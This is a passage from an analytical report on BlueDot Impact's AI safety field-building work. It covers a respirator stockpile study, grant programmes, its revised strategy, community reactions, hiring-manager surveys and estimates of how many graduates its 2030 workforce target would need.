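Founding new organisations has become a large part of BlueDot's work. At MATS, a research training programme, Dewi Erwan now mentors people who want to start AI safety companies or field-building projects. His suggestions in MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* include persuading members of elite military units or winners of mathematics olympiads to move into AI safety. BlueDot had also planned a residency for 10 to 20 entrepreneurs at a time from mid-2026, but its November list of programmes doesn't include one.

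### The startup studio and the respirator stockpile

Incubator weeks worked best for people who already had an idea and the expertise to pursue it. In late 2025, BlueDot tried a second approach, which it called a startup studio, to get founders working on problems it had chosen. Staff would study a problem in depth before recruiting someone to solve it. They looked for serial entrepreneurs because BlueDot considered past success the best predictor of future success.

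BlueDot began with protective equipment for a pandemic. In three weeks, its team interviewed more than 50 experts, asked each for introductions to others, and shared its notes in a document the experts could comment on.

The case for a stockpile rests on a scenario in which an attacker releases ten pathogens at once, each about as contagious as the virus that causes COVID-19 and fatal to 20% of the people it infects. Governments impose lockdowns, but people will stay at home only if they still have food, water and power. The workers who supply these will stop coming to work if they expect to catch a disease and fatally infect their families. BlueDot concluded that a lockdown would collapse unless those workers had good respirators.

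It reported that the US had enough N95 masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. It favoured elastomeric half-mask respirators, which are reusable and need a new filter only every 6 to 12 months. They protect better than N95s and cost less over several months of use.

BlueDot guessed that 30% or more of the population might die if the scenario happened today. With a 20% fatality rate, this requires many people to catch more than one of the ten diseases. If everyone caught exactly one, 20% would die. If everyone caught two and the risks were independent, the share would be:

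1 − 0.8² = 36%

The argument for respirators depends much more on whether essential workers would stay at home than on the exact number of deaths. BlueDot gave a plausible explanation of why they would, but no data. Most of these workers kept working in 2020, though they faced a far less deadly disease.

The other difficulty was funding. BlueDot considered government purchases, investment in a company that would sell pandemic insurance to critical industries, and philanthropy, which it thought was the most likely source. That weakens the case for recruiting serial entrepreneurs, because a stockpile that depends on donations may need a persuasive fundraiser more than someone who can build a business. BlueDot was still testing whether such entrepreneurs would take up the work, and it does not seem to have announced a founder or a company for the stockpile.

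BlueDot Impact kept using the method after the project ended. *A playbook for field strategy*, its guide to the method, recommends about 50 calls in the first 50 days of full-time work on a problem. Writing starts after the first few calls, so experts can criticise the draft while the interviews continue. The draft should identify the biggest obstacle to success before it proposes any action. BlueDot has used this approach to write strategies for disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting pandemics early. It uses these strategies to decide where to send talented people and which projects to help launch.

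### Grants to individuals

BlueDot was also becoming a funder. By November 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million, nearly 18% of all the money it had raised. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists four programmes.

| Programme | Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
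| Media | $20,000 to $200,000 | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | $20,000 to $200,000 | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

The four totals add up to about $11.9 million. BlueDot doesn't account for the other $700,000, which may include earlier grants such as those from the AGI Strategy fund.

Rapid grants began as a way to cover the costs of student projects. Under the terms in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, most were to be between £50 and £1,000, and only current participants and facilitators could apply. They could claim for computing power or software but not for their time. By early 2026 BlueDot had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000. It then raised the limit to $10,000 and extended the scheme to events and community-building. Its reason, given in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, was that some of its best grants had not been for research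 costs.

BlueDot has since doubled the limit again and will now pay for living costs. The total is more than 80 times what it was in early 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* offers a 15-minute application and a promised decision in about five days. This makes it easy to try something, but leaves BlueDot little time to check each proposal. Recipients must send a short report within 60 days of finishing. BlueDot publishes the number of grants but no overall assessment of what they achieved.

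BlueDot gives career transition grants much closer attention. They pay people to leave other work and spend a fixed period moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. BlueDot was still designing them in March 2026, under the name *The Bridge*, and argued that the field's main bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully, rather than ideas or funding. Within about eight months it had made 84 awards. Recipients send weekly updates and return unspent money if they find a full-time job.

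BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants what the money would change, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious they could be. They don't have to show that they couldn't make the move without the grant. This is a reasonable test, since a grant can help someone who would have made the move anyway. But it means BlueDot can't count every recipient who finds a job as someone it brought into the field.

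Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a similar scheme with a stricter rule. It wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions. In May 2026 it began several weeks of evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot, but kept the final decisions for itself, according to its *Career development and transition funding*.

Coefficient Giving also pays for graduate study, which BlueDot generally won't fund because it believes most people have a more direct route into the field. One of Coefficient Giving's examples counts against that belief. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course. A grant paid for her master's degree in machine learning, and she now tests the safety of advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot's rule would probably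 have excluded her, though a single success can't show that a degree is usually worth the time, particularly if AGI is close.

### The current strategy

BlueDot's latest statement of strategy is a post called "What we're building". It was probably published after the first months of 2026, because an early version of BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) does not list it. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* describes it as a strategy for ensuring that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity "have capable owners".

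The 2025 plan started from layers of defence, but BlueDot now starts with individual problems and looks for someone to take responsibility for each. Important problems could still lack an owner in a field of 100,000 people, and a problem with a capable owner might have only a handful of staff. The new goal therefore involves smaller numbers, but it is probably harder to measure, because someone has to judge which problems matter most and whether their owners are capable.

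BlueDot has kept its mission of building a workforce, and it still says that too few people work on making AI go well. But it now advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. This advice makes sense if existing organisations can't employ all of BlueDot's graduates. It also leaves many of them without a salary while they get started, which may partly explain why BlueDot now gives away so much money.

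## Reactions and evidence on the workforce goal

People in AI safety were already arguing about BlueDot's central place in the field before it announced the new plan. In March 2025 Gergo, a field-builder who had helped to found a marketing service for AI safety projects, complained on the EA Forum that whenever someone proposed a course for a local group, others, including grantmakers and experienced organisers, would ask, "Why not just send people to Bluedot?" He admired BlueDot, but thought the question discouraged people from building something useful themselves.

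### The case for local groups

Gergo first noted that BlueDot was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its long courses, including several he had met who impressed him. Jones told him that he had also met impressive people who were rejected, often because they wrote poor applications, and that some got in on their third or fourth attempt. AI Safety Hungary's online course had already accepted people who missed BlueDot's deadline or didn't get a place.

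He also valued what organisers learn by running a group, because jobs at established organisations are hard to get. More organisers would mean more experiments in how to teach the subject. Some organisers go on to larger projects. EffiSciences, which started at the École Normale Supérieure in France, led to two independent organisations, and a director of the Swiss effective altruism group started what is now the Pivotal research fellowship. BlueDot itself came out of the Cambridge group. But Gergo listed these successes from memory and did not say how many local groups had closed without producing anything.

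He still recommended BlueDot for most people, unless a good local group suited them, and advised student organisers against recruiting someone over 30 who would be the only professional in the group.

One researcher replied that technical AI safety is not a local problem, so anyone with the energy to start an organisation should fill a gap in the field rather than copy BlueDot in another city. Another commenter cared more about the quality of recruits than their number, and expected diminishing returns from wider marketing. Gergo agreed that quality mattered more, but said a broad campaign also attracts some exceptional people.

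Nobody could say which approach achieved more for the money. One commenter proposed a measure:

value per dollar = (quality of participants' later research × years by which the course speeds up their careers) ÷ cost per participant

The commenter guessed that BlueDot selected more strictly and spent less on each participant, so a local group would have to speed up careers much more to match it. Gergo pointed to AIS Collab, a volunteer project that had supported about 400 participants for the price of a Zoom subscription. That price leaves out the volunteers' time, and neither Gergo nor the commenter had data on the quality of research or the years saved. Gergo doubted that anyone had studied the question rigorously.

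The commenter added that funders should count their own time as a cost. If a grantmaker spends $3,000 worth of time on each proposal, that adds 30% to the cost of a $10,000 grant but almost nothing to a $25 million grant. Funders may therefore have good reason to prefer BlueDot even if some small groups use each dollar slightly better.

Erwan replied that he agreed with much of the post. He thought people were wrong to avoid a project just because someone else was doing it, and said BlueDot was "still a tiny 6-person team doing a very specific narrow thing". He wanted BlueDot to have a rival, and gave Adidas and Puma as an example of two companies that competition had improved. But BlueDot soon became harder to compete with. In its May 2025 job advertisement, it called its courses "the main pathway" from interest in AI safety to a job in the field, and two months later it received the $25.6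 million grant.

### Responses to the new courses

Few people responded publicly to the August 2025 plan itself. Apart from the dispute over agent foundations, one exchange on the EA Forum was about BlueDot's recruitment style. Its advertisement for a tech lead described an invented ideal candidate, Carol, who would "happily torch 3 months of work" if something better came along. One reader disliked the imitation of Silicon Valley, whose culture they blamed for reckless progress in AI. Others replied that a good job advertisement should put off the wrong people, and that such complaints make organisations afraid to promote their work. No one in the exchange discussed the five layers or the target of 100,000 workers.

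Detailed accounts by participants are also rare. A microbiologist working on science and innovation in Nigeria praised the AGI Strategy course for treating AGI as a problem of incentives and institutions, and for pushing students to design a project. The microbiologist arrived with a vague interest in using genetic sequencing to prepare for pandemics and left with a plan for a mobile laboratory to sample rural areas that have no wastewater system to monitor.

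But nobody in biosecurity had shown interest in the idea. The microbiologist also found the community biased towards certain kinds of people and places, and thought that much of the discussion about AGI strategy took strong institutions and reliable infrastructure for granted. In this case the course seems to have helped with the idea, but not with finding collaborators or money.

A software engineer gave a warmer account of another course in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*. The engineer had done some reading beforehand but still discovered whole areas of the field, and the unit on interpretability changed what the engineer was working on. Both reviewers finished their courses and chose to write about them, so their experiences may not be typical.

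BlueDot's rules for other groups partly settle the argument Gergo started. In 2026 BlueDot told organisers they could adapt its curricula without asking, as long as they gave credit and did not present the course as BlueDot's. They can also use its discussion plans, facilitator training materials and most of its software.

In an official cohort, by contrast, BlueDot pays the facilitator, but every participant must pass its normal admissions process, and the cohort does not run if too few people pass. Those admitted receive a certificate, access to BlueDot's online community and extra help with their careers.

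Some groups have taken up the offer. AI Safety Montréal's AGI Strategy course follows BlueDot's curriculum over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, with 10 to 12 people meeting in person. On the EA Forum, Dillan, a volunteer with a non-technical background, set up a reading group on the same material to gain experience as a facilitator.

This lets the course reach people BlueDot has no room for, and gives organisers the practice Gergo wanted them to have. But groups that follow one curriculum test few new ideas about what to teach. BlueDot also keeps the certificate and career support, which may matter more to job seekers than the readings do.

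### What employers want

The workforce goal depends on whether employers will hire the people BlueDot Impact trains. BlueDot asked more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications what they needed. The managers had the most trouble finding people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared about the risks of AI. A suitable engineer, for example, could turn a vague request into a working system, and a policy lead would already have worked with government. Candidates did not need years of experience in AI safety if they had a strong record elsewhere.

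BlueDot published no figures from these conversations, did not explain how it chose the managers, and described its sample job profiles as composites. It concluded that the biggest barrier for capable people was a lack of context about AI safety, and recommended its own AGI Strategy course as the remedy. The managers' wish for independent workers doesn't show that lack of context is the biggest barrier. An experienced manager can learn about the field in a 25-hour course, but a beginner can't become an experienced manager that way.

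In a larger survey by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running AI safety organisations. *Survey results* lists BlueDot's courses first among recommended training, ahead of the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that several respondents said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired for jobs outside technical research. Respondents struggled to find chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and candidates with policy experience, among others.

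This is the best evidence that employers value BlueDot's teaching, but Barnes does not report how many respondents named each programme. BlueDot may also have come first partly because it had taught far more people than the fellowships had. The survey took place a few months before September 2025, when BlueDot was only beginning to take applications for AGI Strategy, so the respondents were probably judging the older courses, including the twelve-week ones that BlueDot was replacing.

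MATS reached a less encouraging conclusion for beginners. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They said there were many promising junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring falls, so organisations hire people who need little help, even when they can afford more staff.

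Managers who can't risk a mistake also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. Some told Teichman that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A BlueDot facilitator sees each AGI Strategy student for about ten hours, in group discussion.

The interviewees expected AI to make this worse. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it. Organisations therefore expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. In governance, they wanted people who had worked in government, because much of what matters can't be learned from reading.

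Teichman presented these findings as impressions, not a quantitative study, and had fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. MATS chose the organisations itself. It also runs a selective fellowship, so it had its own reasons to study, and perhaps to stress, the need for longer training.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence, broadly agrees, but it draws on both BlueDot's and MATS's interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. It estimates that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, about as many people as BlueDot thought worked full-time in the whole field a year earlier. It finds far fewer programmes for generalists, who run operations, manage projects or build the field. Generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none good enough. The review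 also warns that much of the evidence is old or unreliable, especially on governance.

The interviews and the survey support selective recruitment of experienced people much more than mass training of beginners. A short course suits someone who already has the skills and lacks only the context. Large intakes can still help, because BlueDot has to meet many people to find a few who could run an organisation. BlueDot seems to be moving in this direction. It has advertised an operations job that involves handling more than 1,000 participants a month and helping the top 5% into impactful roles, which would be at least 600 people a year.

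Employers may also be part of the problem. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. If organisations can't recognise good candidates from other industries, training more of them will mainly increase the number of applicants.

### What happened to graduates

In 2025 BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained, or about 20%, worked in high-impact jobs. It now says that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months of completing a course. The two figures don't show an improvement, because the 20% covers everyone trained since 2022, however long ago, while the 25% covers only people who finished. If three-quarters of students finish, as in the older courses, 25% of graduates is about 19% of everyone who started.

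BlueDot's home page already had the 25% figure in March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. BlueDot then counted just over 6,000 alumni, compared with more than 10,000 in November. Either the rate hardly changed as the courses grew, or BlueDot did not recalculate it.

BlueDot published much more detail about its 2022 alignment course. The course received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. BlueDot estimated from applications and CVs that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. It then searched for the 342 online and surveyed them in January 2024, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

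That left 105 people who had entered the field since applying. BlueDot divided them into two groups:

- 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good jobs sooner and do them better.
- 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

In its conclusion, BlueDot counts all 20 as people it added to the field, although in its analysis it said only "most" of them were. If 20 is right, about 6% of the course's students joined the field because of it, at a cost of around £7,500 each. Dividing the same cost among all 105 gives about £1,400 each.

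Some readers on LessWrong objected to the original title of BlueDot's analysis, which described the 37% as "having an impact". One pointed out that working on AI safety is different from having an impact. BlueDot changed the phrase to "working on AI safety".

None of BlueDot's three figures measures the course's counterfactual effect, because none compares participants with similar people who didn't take it. As Bernardi had acknowledged, applicants already cared about the subject, and BlueDot then chose the most promising of them. ChatGPT also came out between the course and the survey and drew far more public attention to AI, which might have led some of the 20 to change careers. The figure of 20 could also be too low, because the 85 may include people who would have given up without the course.

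BlueDot could have looked up the careers of the 108 applicants who did not get a place in 2022, as it did online for its students, and compared the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect, since BlueDot had judged these applicants weaker and some may have taken a later course, but those who only just missed a place would still be a reasonable comparison group. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would give a better comparison.

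*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, is more favourable. It draws on conversations with people who work on AI risk, which suggest that earlier courses, fellowships and events had "large and predictable effects" on them. This is useful evidence about how people enter the field, and BlueDot's students may know better than anyone what changed their minds. But these conversations leave out everyone who took part and then did something else. Coefficient Giving also funds many of these programmes, including BlueDot.

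### How many graduates the goal would need

The target that BlueDot Impact set for 2030 would add 98,000 full-time workers to the field. If BlueDot had to supply all of them and 20% of its graduates took such jobs, it would need:

98,000 ÷ 0.20 = 490,000 graduates

BlueDot Impact says that just over 10,000 people had taken its courses by November 2026, which is about 2% of that number. The result depends heavily on what counts as success.

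| Assumption | Success rate | Graduates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 5,000 people trained by 2025 | 20% | 490,000 |
| BlueDot's claim for graduates in 2026 | 25% | 392,000 |
| People BlueDot thinks it added from the 2022 course, 20 of 342 | 5.8% | About 1.7 million |

The last row is the closest to a counterfactual estimate, but it rests on BlueDot's judgement of 20 people.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the field's starting size at 1,100 to a few thousand people, a range that changes the number of extra workers needed by only a few per cent. Growth matters much more. On a podcast published by BlueDot Impact in October 2026, Erwan put the number of people working full-time to make AI go well at two to three thousand. Steady growth towards 100,000 would have required about 4,400 by then.

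Training 490,000 people in the four years to the end of 2030 would mean more than 120,000 a year. BlueDot trained between 3,000 and 6,000 in 2026. Its earlier target of 100,000 people a year relied on its two-hour introduction. The 20% career-change rate comes mainly from longer courses with selective admissions, so there is no reason to expect it among people who take the introduction.

Fellowships, universities and employers also bring people into the field, so BlueDot would not have to train everyone itself. But everyone who joined would need a job. The organisations whose managers BlueDot interviewed each had fewer than 50 staff. If new organisations stayed that small, the field would need almost 2,000 more of them to employ 98,000 people. BlueDot's own incubator had produced 11 companies by May 2026. AI companies and governments could also employ some of these workers.
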